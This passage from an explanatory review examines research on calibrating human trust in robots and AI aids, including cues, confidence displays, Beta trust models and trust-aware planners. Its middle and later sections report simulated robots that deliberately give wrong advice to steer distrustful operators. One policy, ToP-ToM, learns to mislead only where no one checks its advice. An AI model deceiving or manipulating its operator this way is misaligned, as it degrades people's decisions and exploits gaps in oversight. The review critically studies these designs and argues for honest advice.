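Okamura and Yamada conclude that their cues promoted trust calibration, but they never asked the operators how reliable they thought the drone was. Their two inequalities can produce a different result from a direct comparison of trust with reliability. During the storm, one operator might correctly believe the drone is right 50% of the time but expect to judge only 45% of the photographs correctly. This operator presses "Auto" and gets a warning for over-trust, although their only mistake is underestimating their own accuracy. Another operator in the storm might think the drone is right 80% of the time and expect to be right 85% of the time without it. This operator's trust is 30 percentage points too high, but they press "Manual" and never see a warning.

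The rule therefore detects choices that make a correct inspection less likely, so it is closer to the team-reward objective than its name suggests. It resembles a calibrating robot mainly in its method. When the system works properly, its warning is true and the operator is free to ignore it, whereas the arm's dropped bottles were misleading.

The rule also doesn't account for reasons for choosing "Auto" that have nothing to do with accuracy. Okamura and Yamada expected an automatic inspection to take 10 seconds, a manual one 15, and the flight to the next checkpoint another 10. The operators had 510 seconds to inspect 22 checkpoints. By these estimates, using "Auto" in good weather and "Manual" throughout the storm would take all of that time or slightly more. An operator could therefore choose "Auto" to save time, even with an accurate idea of the drone's reliability. Okamura and Yamada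 suggest accounting for such motives by multiplying $h$ by a coefficient, which would be below 1 for people who want to avoid the manual task, but they did not test this.

The wording of the message raises a similar problem because it does not mention the drone's reliability. An operator could respond by reconsidering how well the drone works in a storm, or could simply do as the message suggests. Okamura and Yamada think the message worked best because it was the only cue to refer to the operator's choice, but referring to the choice would also help if people were just following instructions. The indicator gave the relevant fact but had little effect. Okamura and Yamada suggest that people noticed it without working out what it meant for their next decision, and that they might have worked this out in a longer experiment.

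### When the robot misjudges its own reliability

The main objection to such warnings is that they are only as good as the robot's estimate of its own reliability. The researchers set the simulated drone's success rate, so it was known exactly. For real systems, Okamura and Yamada suggest calculating $\rho$ from models of the sensors and algorithms, and estimating $h$ from the task and conditions or from practice runs. An average for $h$ would be wrong for some people. For example, an operator with poor eyesight could get a warning when the drone was the better inspector.

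In the pothole task, occasional false warnings would do little harm. Suppose that the written message always raises the rate of manual inspection by 41 percentage points, as it did in the storm compared with no cue. A justified warning then adds about 15 points to accuracy, because operators are 36 points better than the drone in bad weather. A false warning in good weather lowers accuracy by under 4 points, because the drone is 9 points better than operators in those conditions. The warnings would help on average as long as more than one in five were justified. This assumes that operators keep paying attention to warnings that are often wrong, which they might not. Missing warnings may be more dangerous. If fog degrades the drone's camera and its software does not detect this, an operator who has come to expect warnings may assume that the drone is working well.

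Displays of confidence have the same weakness. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an AI system helped 126 people identify American cities from photographs. The participants made a first guess, saw the system's answer and its confidence, and then made a final choice. The system was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third. The rate of misuse (adopting wrong advice) was 41% with the overconfident system and 28% with the calibrated one. The rate of disuse (rejecting correct advice) was 83% with the underconfident system and 73% with the calibrated one. Participants' accuracy rose by 12 percentage points between first guess and final choice with the calibrated system, and by about 7 with each of the other two.

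Only 26% of participants with the overconfident system and 29% of those with the underconfident one described its confidence correctly. Most thought it was about right. They had no feedback on their answers, so they could check the system only against their own guesses. An operator who gets no feedback likewise can't guard against a robot whose stated confidence is wrong.

False messages can also lead people to act against what they have seen for themselves. In *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (Perkins, Khavas and Robinette, 2021), online participants played a search-and-rescue game with a robot and decided in each of ten rounds whether to add the robot's findings to the team's score. One robot earned points every round but said after the third that it would not be able to identify targets accurately in the next. The number of participants using its findings fell from 23 to 13. Another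 robot lost points every round but apologised and promised to do better, and the number using its findings rose from 10 to 18. The results are preliminary, but both messages moved people away from the better choice.

A robot that can better estimate when it is wrong should give better warnings. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) tested this with two image classifiers in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*. Both classifiers labelled 80% of images correctly and displayed a request for help when their confidence was low. The first measured confidence by the probability it assigned to its chosen label, which is often high even when the label is wrong. The second used a separate neural network trained to output 1 for correct labels and 0 for wrong ones. For each of 50 images, the participant saw either "I Need Assistance" or "I Do Not Need Assistance" and had five seconds to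 decide whether to label the image themselves.

In the first round of the experiment, eight people worked with both classifiers. With the classifier that could recognize its own errors, they missed an average of 2.4 wrong labels, compared with 4.8 with the other, and took over unnecessarily 4.1 times instead of 9.4. Each classifier made about ten errors in 50 images, so the difference in missed errors accounts for the rise in team accuracy from 90% to 95%. Simply making people more or less willing to rely on the machine would have reduced one kind of mistake and increased the other. Both fell, which means people became better at telling the classifier's good labels from its bad ones, an improvement in resolution.

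Participants also reported 34% more trust in the second classifier, and eight new participants reported 52% more in another round. It is hard to say whether this made their trust more accurate, because the classifiers were equally reliable at labelling. Part of the increase may be trust in the requests for help, which were more reliable. Warmsley and colleagues describe the rise in trust as a by-product.

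The first system's rule for requesting help could work against calibration. The system sent a request when the classifier's confidence fell below a threshold, which started at 50%. Each time the participant ignored a request, the threshold dropped by five percentage points, making later requests less frequent. This suits someone who ignores unnecessary requests, but someone who over-trusts the classifier and ignores justified requests would also get fewer of them. In the second round, a neural network trained on data from the first determined when to send requests.

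All 16 participants were engineers and scientists with AI experience who worked at the laboratory that ran the study. Warmsley and colleagues also acknowledge that no known method can guarantee accurate self-assessment, especially for a complex system in a new situation. Operators often need a warning most in such situations.

### Does better judgment outlast the warnings?

Turning off the cues before a second storm would test whether an operator has learned when the drone fails, or merely follows the cues and will go back to old habits without them. *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation* (Okamura, 2020) reports a similar experiment, its second on pothole inspection, with 70 people. The weather changed twice, with eight checkpoints in each period, and the written message now appeared for under-trust as well as over-trust. However, the groups that had cues kept them throughout.

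Operators with cues manually inspected 19% of the checkpoints in good weather, 50% in the storm that followed, and 22% when good weather returned. Without cues, the figures were 23%, 28% and 26%. During the storm, the cue appeared at 48% of the third to fifth checkpoints but 19% of the next three. Operators were therefore making fewer choices that triggered a warning, which could reflect either learning or obedience.

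The groups that began in a storm give a better indication. Operators without cues inspected 46% of the checkpoints manually in the first storm, 32% in the good weather that followed, and 63% in the second storm. Those with cues went from 45% to 22% and then 71%. By the second storm, operators who had never seen a warning were behaving much like those who had. Okamura suggests that 16 inspections had been enough for most of them to learn how the system worked. If so, the cues mainly helped operators learn sooner what they would have learned anyway, which can still be valuable when the first storm is dangerous.

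In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues did remove their support. During ten practice tasks, participants learned whether the system was overconfident, underconfident or accurate, and saw whether each of their answers was correct. They then did 30 tasks without feedback. After the practice, 74% of those with the overconfident system and 76% of those with the underconfident one described its confidence correctly, about three times as many as in the first experiment.

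The effect lasted into the 30 tasks, but it didn't improve people's decisions overall. With the overconfident system, misuse fell from 41% to 32% while disuse rose from 73% to 80%. People improved on their first guesses by 8 percentage points, not significantly different from the 7 points without support. Participants had learned that the system exaggerated its confidence, and they also came to trust its answers less, although it was still right 70% of the time.

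The message about overconfidence may have made this worse. Its example was a system that claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the actual gap was 10. A participant who subtracted 20 points from an average confidence of 80% would have expected the system to be right only 60% of the time. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the example for the underconfident system exaggerated the gap in the opposite direction, and people still did not follow that system's advice more often. People may find it hard to believe that a system with inaccurate confidence can still give useful answers.

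In the search-and-rescue game, the effect of the messages faded after about two rounds. Perkins and colleagues' participants could see the robot's score after each decision and came to ignore messages that contradicted it. Li and colleagues' participants saw no scores during the 30 tasks. How long a cue's effect lasts may therefore depend on whether the operator can check the cue. None of these experiments established whether a true warning about a robot leaves its operator with a more accurate estimate of the robot's reliability a day or a week later.

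### Predicting whether a cue will help

Okamura and Yamada's rule counts doubtful choices without considering what the operator has learned from each task. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, tried to decide more precisely when a cue is worth giving. Their system, Pred-RC, makes two predictions before each task. One is the probability $r_1$ that the person will leave the task to the AI if the cue appears, and the other is the probability $r_0$ if it does not. It compares both with $p$, the AI's probability of success, and shows the cue when

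$$|r_0 - p| - |r_1 - p| > \tau,$$

where the threshold $\tau$ controls how sparing the system is. (The paper prints the inequality the other way round, but its explanation and examples follow this version.)

The tasks were CAPTCHAs, distorted images of five characters that the person could either read or leave to an AI. The AI had trained on only some styles of image and did much better with those. The cue was the AI's confidence in its answer. To predict people's choices, Fukuchi and Yamada trained a neural network on the decisions of 151 people who had been shown cues at random. The network's inputs were the images each person had seen, the cues, and the person's earlier choices. It predicted with up to 82% accuracy whether a person would read an image or leave it to the AI.

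In one case, Pred-RC predicted a 35% chance that a participant would leave an image to the AI without the cue and a 66% chance with it. The AI's probability of success was 85%, so the cue would reduce the gap between that and the participant's probability of relying on the AI from 50 points to about 20. Pred-RC showed the cue, and the participant correctly chose the AI.

Fukuchi and Yamada tested the system with 52 new people and scored them on whether they used the AI for exactly the images it could read. Scores dropped as cues became rarer when the cues appeared at random, but changed little when Pred-RC chose when to show them. The comparison was not fully randomized, because the people who saw random cues came from the earlier data collection.

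Many participants also seem to have learned where the AI's abilities ended. Of the 45 who left comments, 21 had used features such as a blue background to decide who should read an image. These comments are direct evidence of resolution, which the pothole experiment did not provide. The prediction model had learned the same pattern, which led to a mistake when one participant saw the AI fail three times in a row and stopped using it. When another blue image appeared, Pred-RC still predicted a 96% chance that the participant would choose the AI, so it showed no cue, and the participant read an image that the AI would have got right.

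Pred-RC's objective is to make the probability that the person relies on the AI equal to the probability that the AI succeeds, which can conflict with team reward. Suppose that the AI succeeds 70% of the time at a task and the person 50%. The team does best if the person always uses the AI. If the person uses it 70% of the time, the reliance rate matches the AI's reliability, but the team succeeds only 64% of the time. Pred-RC would then withhold a cue that would make the person use the AI every time. The problem mattered less in the experiment, because the AI's estimated probability of success was mostly close to 0 or 1. The conflict arises because the method doesn't account for how well the person would do the task, a limitation that Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge.

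They also chose a cue that is not strictly accurate. The system had an estimate of the AI's probability of success, fitted to actual results, but people in a pilot study made better choices when they saw the AI's raw confidence instead. Fukuchi and Yamada think this was because the raw figures were more evenly spread. A designer who wanted operators to know the AI's reliability would have a reason to show the fitted estimate, even if the operators made slightly worse choices.

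### Assistants that respond to the level of trust

Other systems estimate how much the person trusts the machine and adjust their communication accordingly. Azevedo-Sa (2020) applied this to cars that drive themselves but may need the driver to take over. The system detects under-trust and over-trust, then encourages wary drivers and warns overconfident ones. Trust rose in the first group and fell in the second, and the average time drivers spent with miscalibrated trust fell by about 40%. Unlike the pothole results, this figure concerns the gap between trust and reliability.

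The AI assistant in *Adjust for Trust* responds to trust in a simpler way. Doctors diagnosed patients from a list of symptoms, and other participants answered science questions. After every problem, they rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. The assistant added an explanation supporting its next answer if the rating was below 5, and gave reasons why its answer might be wrong if the rating was above 8. With a real language model, people whose trust was low rejected 44% of its correct answers instead of 65%, and those whose trust was high accepted 42% of its wrong answers instead of 56%. These percentages cover only problems on which the person had first disagreed with the model.

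This rule depends only on how much the person trusts the assistant, not on whether the assistant deserves it. In one version of the science task, a simulated assistant exaggerated its confidence and was right 64% of the time, compared with 67% for people working alone, so low trust in it was reasonable. Yet supporting explanations helped most in this version, and they reduced the total of both kinds of mistake. The most likely reason is that people used the explanations to judge individual answers, which could improve their decisions whether or not their overall trust had been wrong.

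The experiment also included a form of steering. When trust was low, some participants saw a message that the AI was thinking, followed by its answer ten seconds later, although it did no extra reasoning. This made little difference to their decisions. Over-reliance did fall when people with high trust had to wait ten seconds, with the AI's answer in view, before submitting their own.

All these interventions depended on people reporting their trust. The same study also tested five methods of estimating the ratings from the assistant's record and the person's answers. The best method's estimates had a correlation of 0.51 with the reported ratings. No method had an F1 score above 0.5 for detecting either low or high trust. F1 combines missed cases and false detections, and a perfect detector scores 1. With estimates this poor, an assistant would often argue against its own answer to a person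 who already doubted it.

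## A search robot that gains from being distrusted

Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that can do better by deepening its operator's distrust, whereas the assistants described above tried to change a distrustful person's mind. When the operator tends to do the opposite of what the robot recommends, it recommends the opposite of what would help. The wrong advice lowers the operator's trust further, which makes the operator easier to steer.

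The robot and the operator search 15 sites in a town for threats. The robot enters each site first, estimates the danger and recommends that the operator either wear protective gear or go without it. The gear is heavy and slows the search down, but an operator who meets a threat without it gets hurt. Combining the losses of health and time with the weights that Guo and colleagues chose gives these scores for each site:

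| | Operator wears gear | Operator goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Threat inside | −61 | −110 |
| No threat | −50 | −6 |

Wearing the gear is the better choice when the chance of a threat is above 47%. At a site where the chance is 90%, the team loses 59.9 points on average with the gear and 99.6 without it.

The sites' danger levels are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so even a robot that knew each level exactly could correctly predict whether a threat was inside only 75% of the time on average. It would nearly always be right at a site with a danger level of 95%, but could only guess at one with a level of 50%. The simulated operator has one level of trust for all of these sites, so their trust has no resolution.

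### How trust changes

The model represents trust by a Beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers. The first, $\alpha$, measures the operator's good experiences with the robot, and the second, $\beta$, the bad ones. The operator's expected trust is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. After site $n$ the two numbers become

$$(\alpha_{n+1},\ \beta_{n+1}) = \big(\alpha_n + w^s p_n,\ \beta_n + w^f(1-p_n)\big),$$

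where $p_n$ is 1 if the recommendation matched what was inside the site and 0 if it did not. (This version of the rule comes from a 2023 paper by the same researchers, because the labels for success and failure in the 2021 version are inconsistent.) The weights are $w^s = 10$ for a success and $w^f = 20$ for a failure. An operator who starts with $\alpha = 50$ and $\beta = 100$ has trust of 0.33. One correct recommendation raises it to 60/160, or 0.375, and one wrong recommendation lowers it to 50/170, or 0.29.

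The rule has some support from human data. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) tested it on trust ratings from 39 people, who worked with four simulated drones and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Its predictions had a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. The rule also reproduces how trust stabilizes, because each new event matters less as experience accumulates.

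However, trust need not settle at the robot's reliability. If the robot is right with probability $r$, trust in this model approaches

$$\frac{r\,w^s}{r\,w^s + (1-r)\,w^f},$$

which equals $r$ only when successes and failures have the same weight. With the weights in the search mission, an operator would end up with trust of 0.6 in a robot that was right 75% of the time. Real people may be less severe. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, fitted the same model to 130 people who used a threat detector that was right 62% to 70% of the time. For the 91 people in the largest group, the average weights were 2.21 for a success and 1.88 for a failure. With those weights, trust in a detector that was right 66% of the time would settle at about 0.70.

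### Ignoring advice and doing the opposite

In the simulations, the operator follows the robot's advice with a probability equal to their expected trust. Guo and colleagues compare two models of what the operator does otherwise. In the disuse model, the operator ignores the robot and relies on an intelligence report from before the mission, which is less accurate than the robot's scan. If the report puts the danger at 70%, the operator wears the gear 70% of the time. In the reverse psychology model, the operator does the opposite of what the robot recommends.

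Doing the opposite of what the robot advises can be sensible. When there are only two options, an adviser who is wrong 80% of the time is as useful as one who is right 80% of the time, provided the listener knows it. An operator who thinks the robot is right only a third of the time therefore has good reason to reverse its advice. The operator's mistake is underestimating the robot, which could be right 75% of the time.

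Suppose the robot puts the danger at a site at 90%, and the operator has trust of one third and follows the reverse psychology model. If the robot recommends the gear, the operator wears it a third of the time, and the team's expected score is −86.4 points. If the robot recommends going without, the operator wears the gear two thirds of the time, and the expected score rises to −73.1. A robot that maximizes task reward therefore gives the wrong advice. The same holds at the last site to be searched whenever trust is below one half.

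When there are more sites to search, the wrong advice also helps the planner later. There is a 90% chance that the operator will find a threat inside and see that the robot was wrong, which lowers trust to 0.29. At the next site, the operator will then do the opposite of what the robot recommends 71% of the time instead of 67%. Correct advice would probably have raised trust to 0.375, which is closer to one half. At one half, the operator is as likely to wear the gear as not, whatever the robot recommends. The planner gains as trust moves away from one half in either direction, and an operator with trust of 0.1 is as easy to steer as one with trust of 0.9.

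Low trust is also easier to reach, because failures have twice the weight of successes. A robot that always gives its best advice ends up with trust of 0.6, and the operator then makes the better choice 60% of the time. A robot that always gives the opposite advice is right only 25% of the time, so trust falls towards 0.14. The operator then makes the better choice 86% of the time. This explains why Guo and colleagues' planner starts giving wrong advice while trust is still slightly above one half. At the last site, where future trust no longer matters, the planner switches at exactly one half.

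Under the disuse model the incentive disappears. Suppose that the intelligence report also puts the danger at 90%. With trust of one third, the operator wears the gear 93% of the time if the robot recommends it and 60% of the time if the robot advises against it. In general, if $q$ is the chance that the operator would make the better choice alone and $\theta$ is trust, the chance of the better choice is

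$$\theta + (1-\theta)q \ \text{ after correct advice,} \qquad (1-\theta)q \ \text{ after wrong advice.}$$

Correct advice is better by $\theta$, so it never does worse. Its benefit also grows with trust, which gives the robot a reason to earn more trust.

That second result depends on the robot judging more accurately than the operator. When Guo and colleagues had the planner treat the intelligence report as the accurate source, low trust became more valuable because the operator did better alone. The case of the arm that dropped bottles on purpose was similar, since its operator could handle the glass more safely.

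### What the simulations found

Guo and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated missions for each combination of assumptions. The averages below are for a robot with an accurate scanner and an operator whose trust starts at 0.33. The next part explains the "trust bonus", an extra reward for gaining trust.

| Robot maximizes | Robot assumes | Operator's actual behavior | Task reward | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
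| Task reward | Reverse psychology | Reverse psychology | −768 | 0.22 |
| Task reward | Reverse psychology | Disuse | −809 | 0.22 |
| Task reward | Disuse | Disuse | −711 | 0.48 |
| Task reward | Disuse | Reverse psychology | −878 | 0.48 |
| Task reward and trust bonus | Reverse psychology | Reverse psychology | −833 | 0.35 |
| Task reward and trust bonus | Reverse psychology | Disuse | −763 | 0.35 |

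An operator who always made the better choice would average about −676, and one who tossed a coin at each site about −851. Giving a reverse-psychology operator correct advice therefore scores worse (−878) than the coin toss, and manipulating them raises the score by 110 points.

The team with the manipulating robot did better when the operator trusted the robot less at the start. Its average reward was −768 when initial trust was 0.33 and −798 when it was 0.67. Guo and colleagues attribute this to failures affecting trust more than successes do, which lets the robot reach very low trust faster than very high trust.

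Manipulation works badly if the robot has misjudged the operator. A robot that expects reverse psychology gives wrong advice to an operator who sometimes follows it and otherwise decides alone, a pattern called disuse. The team then scores −809, 98 points less than if the robot had correctly assumed disuse. A more accurate scanner doesn't help, because it makes the robot more consistently wrong. With a much less accurate one, the team scores −803.

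The operator's final trust of 0.22 is close to the accuracy of the robot's advice, which is right about 25% of the time because the robot nearly always recommends the opposite of its best guess. But it is more than 50 percentage points below the accuracy the robot is capable of. The operator began by underestimating the robot, and the robot then made the low estimate come true. This is the loophole in the calibration objective from the first section, and it appears here even though nobody asked the robot to calibrate trust. A researcher who compared the operator's trust at the end of the mission only with the robot's record would think it was well calibrated.

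Guo and colleagues object to the manipulation because it could make the operator stop using the robot in the long run. *AI, Pluralism, and (Social) Compensation* (2024) raises a related worry about its own model, where deceiving the user can be an AI system's best strategy. The user may begin to consciously question the system's signals and lose all trust in it. In the search mission, though, wrong advice never makes the operator stop using the robot, so the simulation can't measure how much harm this would do.

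### Paying the robot to gain trust

The first remedy adds a bonus to the robot's reward whenever its recommendation is correct and trust rises. The bonus at site $k$ is $80/(1+e^{0.5k})$, or about 30 points at the first site, 6 at the fifth and half a point at the tenth. Guo and colleagues made the bonus shrink so that the robot would build trust early and concentrate on the task later.

At the first site the bonus is large enough to stop the robot from manipulating the operator. With a danger level of 90%, recommending the gear earns the bonus 90% of the time and recommending the opposite earns it 10% of the time. That difference is worth 24 points, more than the 13 points gained by giving the wrong advice. By the fifth site the difference is worth only 5 points. An operator who starts with trust of 0.33 needs five correct recommendations in a row to reach 0.5, and a robot that is right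 75% of the time achieves this in only about one mission in four. In many missions the bonus probably becomes too small before trust is high enough to make correct advice the better choice without it, and the robot goes back to manipulating.

The results fit this explanation. With the bonus, final trust averaged 0.35, and its standard deviation across missions rose from 0.05 to 0.12. The team scored 65 points lower than with the robot that manipulated freely. When trust started at 0.67, the bonus lowered the team's score by only 3 points and raised final trust from 0.60 to 0.63. The bonus therefore works best when operators already trust the robot, which is when the robot has the least reason to mislead them.

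The bonus has a more favorable effect when the robot assumes reverse psychology but the operator is actually of the disuse kind. It then raises the score from −809 to −763 by making the robot give correct advice more often.

### Setting a limit on the cost

The shrinking bonus came with no rule for choosing its size. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, supply one that limits how much task reward the robot can give up. They use reward shaping, a technique from reinforcement learning in which a designer adds an extra reward to guide what an agent learns. The extra reward here depends on a potential $\Phi$, a number attached to each state of the operator's trust:

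$$R^t(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

When trust moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, the robot receives the new state's potential, discounted by $\gamma = 0.9$, and pays back the old one's. What it receives after one site it pays back at the next, so almost everything cancels over a mission. The discounted total for $N$ sites is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\gamma^{n-1}\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{n+1}) - \Phi(s_n)\big) = \gamma^N\,\Phi(s_{N+1}) - \Phi(s_1).$$

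This sum telescopes, meaning that all its terms cancel except those for the operator's trust at the start and end. The robot can't change trust at the start, so the extra reward depends only on trust at the end.

The limit follows in a few steps. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy that earns the most task reward and $\pi'$ the policy that earns the most when the extra reward is included. Write $V(\pi)$ for a policy's expected task reward. Since $\pi'$ is the best policy for the combined reward,

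$$V(\pi') + \gamma^N\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\Phi(s_{N+1})] \ \ge\ V(\pi^*) + \gamma^N\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\Phi(s_{N+1})],$$

where the potential at the start has dropped out because it is the same on both sides. Rearranging gives

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\pi') \ \le\ \gamma^N\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\Phi(s_{N+1})] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\Phi(s_{N+1})]\big).$$

The left side is the task reward the robot gives up. If the potentials of any two possible final states differ by at most $\varepsilon/\gamma^N$, this loss can't exceed $\varepsilon$. The designer picks $\varepsilon$ and then looks for the potential that encourages trust most strongly within that limit.

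For the search mission, Guo and colleagues choose a potential proportional to $\alpha$, the operator's good experiences:

$$\Phi(\alpha,\beta) = \frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^N N w^s}\,\alpha.$$

Each correct recommendation adds $w^s$ to $\alpha$. Substituting this into the telescoped sum shows that the scheme gives the robot $\varepsilon/N$ points for each correct recommendation, valued at the start of the mission, plus a constant that the robot can't influence.

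A small $\varepsilon$ removes manipulation only where manipulation gains little, which is why it reduces the team's reward so little. With $\varepsilon = 30$ and 15 sites, the fee is 2 points. At the first site in the earlier example, wrong advice gains 13 points immediately, while the fee gives correct advice an advantage of only 1.6, so the robot will still mislead that operator.

The simulations are consistent with this. At a first site with a danger level of 6%, the correct advice is to go without the gear. With no extra reward, the robot recommended this only when trust was above about one half. With $\varepsilon = 30$, it also did so at somewhat lower trust, and with $\varepsilon = 300$, it did so at most trust levels.

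But a limit of 300 is too high to constrain the robot in this task. The better choice at a site beats the worse one by 23 points on average, and discounting caps the total over any number of sites at ten times that, or 233 points. A policy that always led the operator to the worse choice would typically stay within the limit. The theorem is still correct, but it gives no useful guarantee at the setting that made the robot give mostly correct advice.

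### Aiming at a target instead of a maximum

Guo and colleagues also describe a version that aims at a chosen level of trust $t^*$, though they didn't simulate it. The robot earns extra reward when the operator's trust moves toward $t^*$ and is penalized when it moves away. The trust-seeking version rewards every increase in trust, including increases that lead to over-trust, while the target version rewards a decrease when trust is above $t^*$. If the designer sets $t^*$ to the robot's reliability, the objective is close to calibrated trust.

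This extra reward differs from the calibration objective in the first section because its sum telescopes. One suitable potential is a negative multiple of the distance between trust and $t^*$. The extra reward then depends on how far trust is from the target after the last site, whereas the calibration objective adds up the gap at every step. A robot could therefore leave the operator badly mistaken for most of the mission and still receive the full extra reward.

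In the Beta model, trust falls only when the robot's advice is wrong. If the operator's trust is 0.9 and the target is 0.75, a correct recommendation moves trust further from the target and a wrong one moves it closer, so the robot would earn extra reward for giving an over-trusting operator bad advice. A robot that could state its own accuracy would not need to give bad advice to lower trust, but the model has no rule for how such a statement changes trust.

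Even a robot that hit the target would leave the operator's trust without resolution, because the target is the same at every site.

### Manipulation that stays hidden

Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023), in *ToP-ToM*, instead reward trust only when it is low. They tested this in a simulation of the card game Cheat. An opponent lays cards face down and claims they all have a certain rank, and the operator decides whether to accuse the opponent of cheating. The robot advises the operator and knows whether the opponent is cheating, though the operator doesn't know this. The name ToP-ToM refers to theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe.

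Yu and colleagues use a Beta model of trust, but in their version trust changes only when the operator makes an accusation, because the cards are turned over only then. If the operator stays silent, nobody finds out whether the robot's advice was right.

Suppose a distrustful operator tends to do the opposite of what the robot recommends. When the opponent is cheating, the robot can advise against an accusation. The operator then accuses the opponent, which benefits the team, and the cards show that the robot was wrong. When the opponent is honest, the robot can recommend an accusation. The operator stays silent, which is again best for the team, but the cards stay face down, so the robot's error isn't revealed.

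The researchers trained three policies on 8,000 simulated games. One earned reward only for team performance, one also earned a constant bonus for trust, and ToP-ToM earned the bonus only while trust was below 0.5. (The text of the paper once gives the opposite condition, but the formula and the results fit this one.) They counted the cases in which each policy successfully used reverse psychology on a distrustful operator, and measured how often the operator made the right call:

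| Policy | Reverse psychology, opponent cheating | Reverse psychology, opponent honest | Right calls at low trust | Right calls overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team performance only | 3,484 | 454 | 73% | 74% |
| Constant trust bonus | 1,338 | 1,547 | 54% | 68% |
| ToP-ToM | 192 | 1,468 | 42% | 63% |
| Random advice | not counted | not counted | 53% | 61% |

ToP-ToM almost eliminated manipulation that the operator could discover, but it used hidden manipulation more than three times as often as the policy that optimized only team reward. Yu and colleagues consider this a good balance. They say the best policy would use reverse psychology on a distrustful operator only when the opponent is honest, because trust is not lost in that case.

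By the standard of calibrated trust, this is a poor outcome. The bonus rewards the robot for the operator's trust, not for the quality of its advice, so the robot learns to give wrong advice when no one will check it. Performance was also weak. Distrustful operators made fewer right calls with ToP-ToM than with random advice, and the overall advantage over random advice was two percentage points. In the search mission, the operator always sees whether a threat was inside, so the robot cannot hide bad advice this way, but few real tasks give such complete feedback.

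### Do people do the opposite?

All of these results come from simulated operators. To support the reverse psychology model, Guo and colleagues cite a 2011 study of people using reverse psychology on each other. Gizmodo reports that about two thirds of the 200 students in a 2011 survey, co-authored by the psychologist Paul Nail, said they regularly used reverse psychology. But these students were the persuaders, like the robot in the simulation, so their answers don't show how often the people they tried it on did the opposite of what they were told. The survey also didn't involve robots.

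In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) had 45 people search 100 simulated houses with a drone of this kind. They programmed it to assume reverse psychology when planning its advice, with a bonus for gaining trust. They measured how well the Beta model predicted trust but not whether the participants reversed the advice, and they recommended trying other behavior models in future.

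Later data from nearly the same task are evidence against reverse psychology. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat and Shi (2023) recorded how often people chose what a robot recommended at 40 sites. In one experiment, 24 people worked with a robot that did not adapt to their priorities, and their trust averaged 0.42. If they had followed the advice with that probability and otherwise done the opposite, they would have agreed with the robot at about 17 sites, but they agreed at 28. Agreement was also well above the reverse psychology prediction in the study's five other conditions, where trust averaged between 0.45 and 0.73.

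These figures fit the disuse model, which predicts agreement at 28 of 40 sites if people whose trust is 0.42 make the recommended choice about half the time when they decide alone. The comparison is imperfect because a slider rating isn't a probability of following advice, and the average could hide a few participants who did the opposite of what the robot advised. Still, people with low trust agreed with the robot far more often than they opposed it.

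Participants in Chung and Yang's experiment had a third option, which was to check the photographs themselves before responding to the detector. The 25 people with the lowest trust, whom Chung and Yang call disbelievers, had typical trust ratings of about 0.12. The reverse psychology model predicts that they would oppose the detector 88% of the time. Instead, they checked the photographs in 78% of trials and followed the detector without checking in another 18%. That leaves about 4% of trials in which they could have acted against an alert they hadn't checked, compared with 7% in the largest group.

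The disbelievers detected threats about as well as the others, but they lost points on a second task because they had to leave it while they checked. Their total was 963 points, against 1,082 for the largest group. Neither of Guo and colleagues' models includes checking, although it may be what distrustful operators do most when they can. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends judging trust-aware agents by whether people delegate, verify and intervene appropriately, rather than by people's approval alone.

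Research on other kinds of advice supports this. For *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024), Love, Gronau and colleagues asked 89 people to estimate a quantity and then revise their answer after seeing a machine's recommendation. People tended to average the two numbers, which moved their answers towards the machine's rather than away from it. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, some participants who distrusted a robot adviser's moral judgment treated its advice as one input among others.

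People sometimes resist a robot on purpose. *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* discusses reactance, a negative response to feeling that something threatens one's freedom to decide. Reactance could produce the behavior in the reverse psychology model, but the cause would be partly how the robot gives its advice, not only a low estimate of its accuracy. A robot that responded to such resistance with deliberately wrong advice would not address that cause.

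Some of the same researchers have since changed their model. In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) model disuse by assuming that an operator who ignores the advice tends to pick the option with the higher expected reward. They say this removes the manipulation as long as the robot and the operator have the same priorities, and that the robot then needs no bonus for gaining trust.

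In the 2021 simulations with distrustful operators and an accurate robot, wrongly assuming disuse lowers the score by 110 points, and wrongly assuming reverse psychology lowers it by 98. These losses suggest that if the robot can't tell the operators apart, a designer should assume disuse to get the higher average score, unless there is evidence that at least 47% of them reverse the advice. A third option, assuming reverse psychology and adding the trust bonus, is not the best choice at any percentage. Given the evidence from people so far, a robot built purely for team reward should give these operators its honest advice.

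## A decision aid that varies how much it shows

The search robot influenced its operator by changing its advice. A robot can also keep its advice honest and vary how much of the supporting evidence it shows the operator. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built such a controller in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*. They describe its purpose as calibrating trust, but it maximizes a reward measured in seconds.

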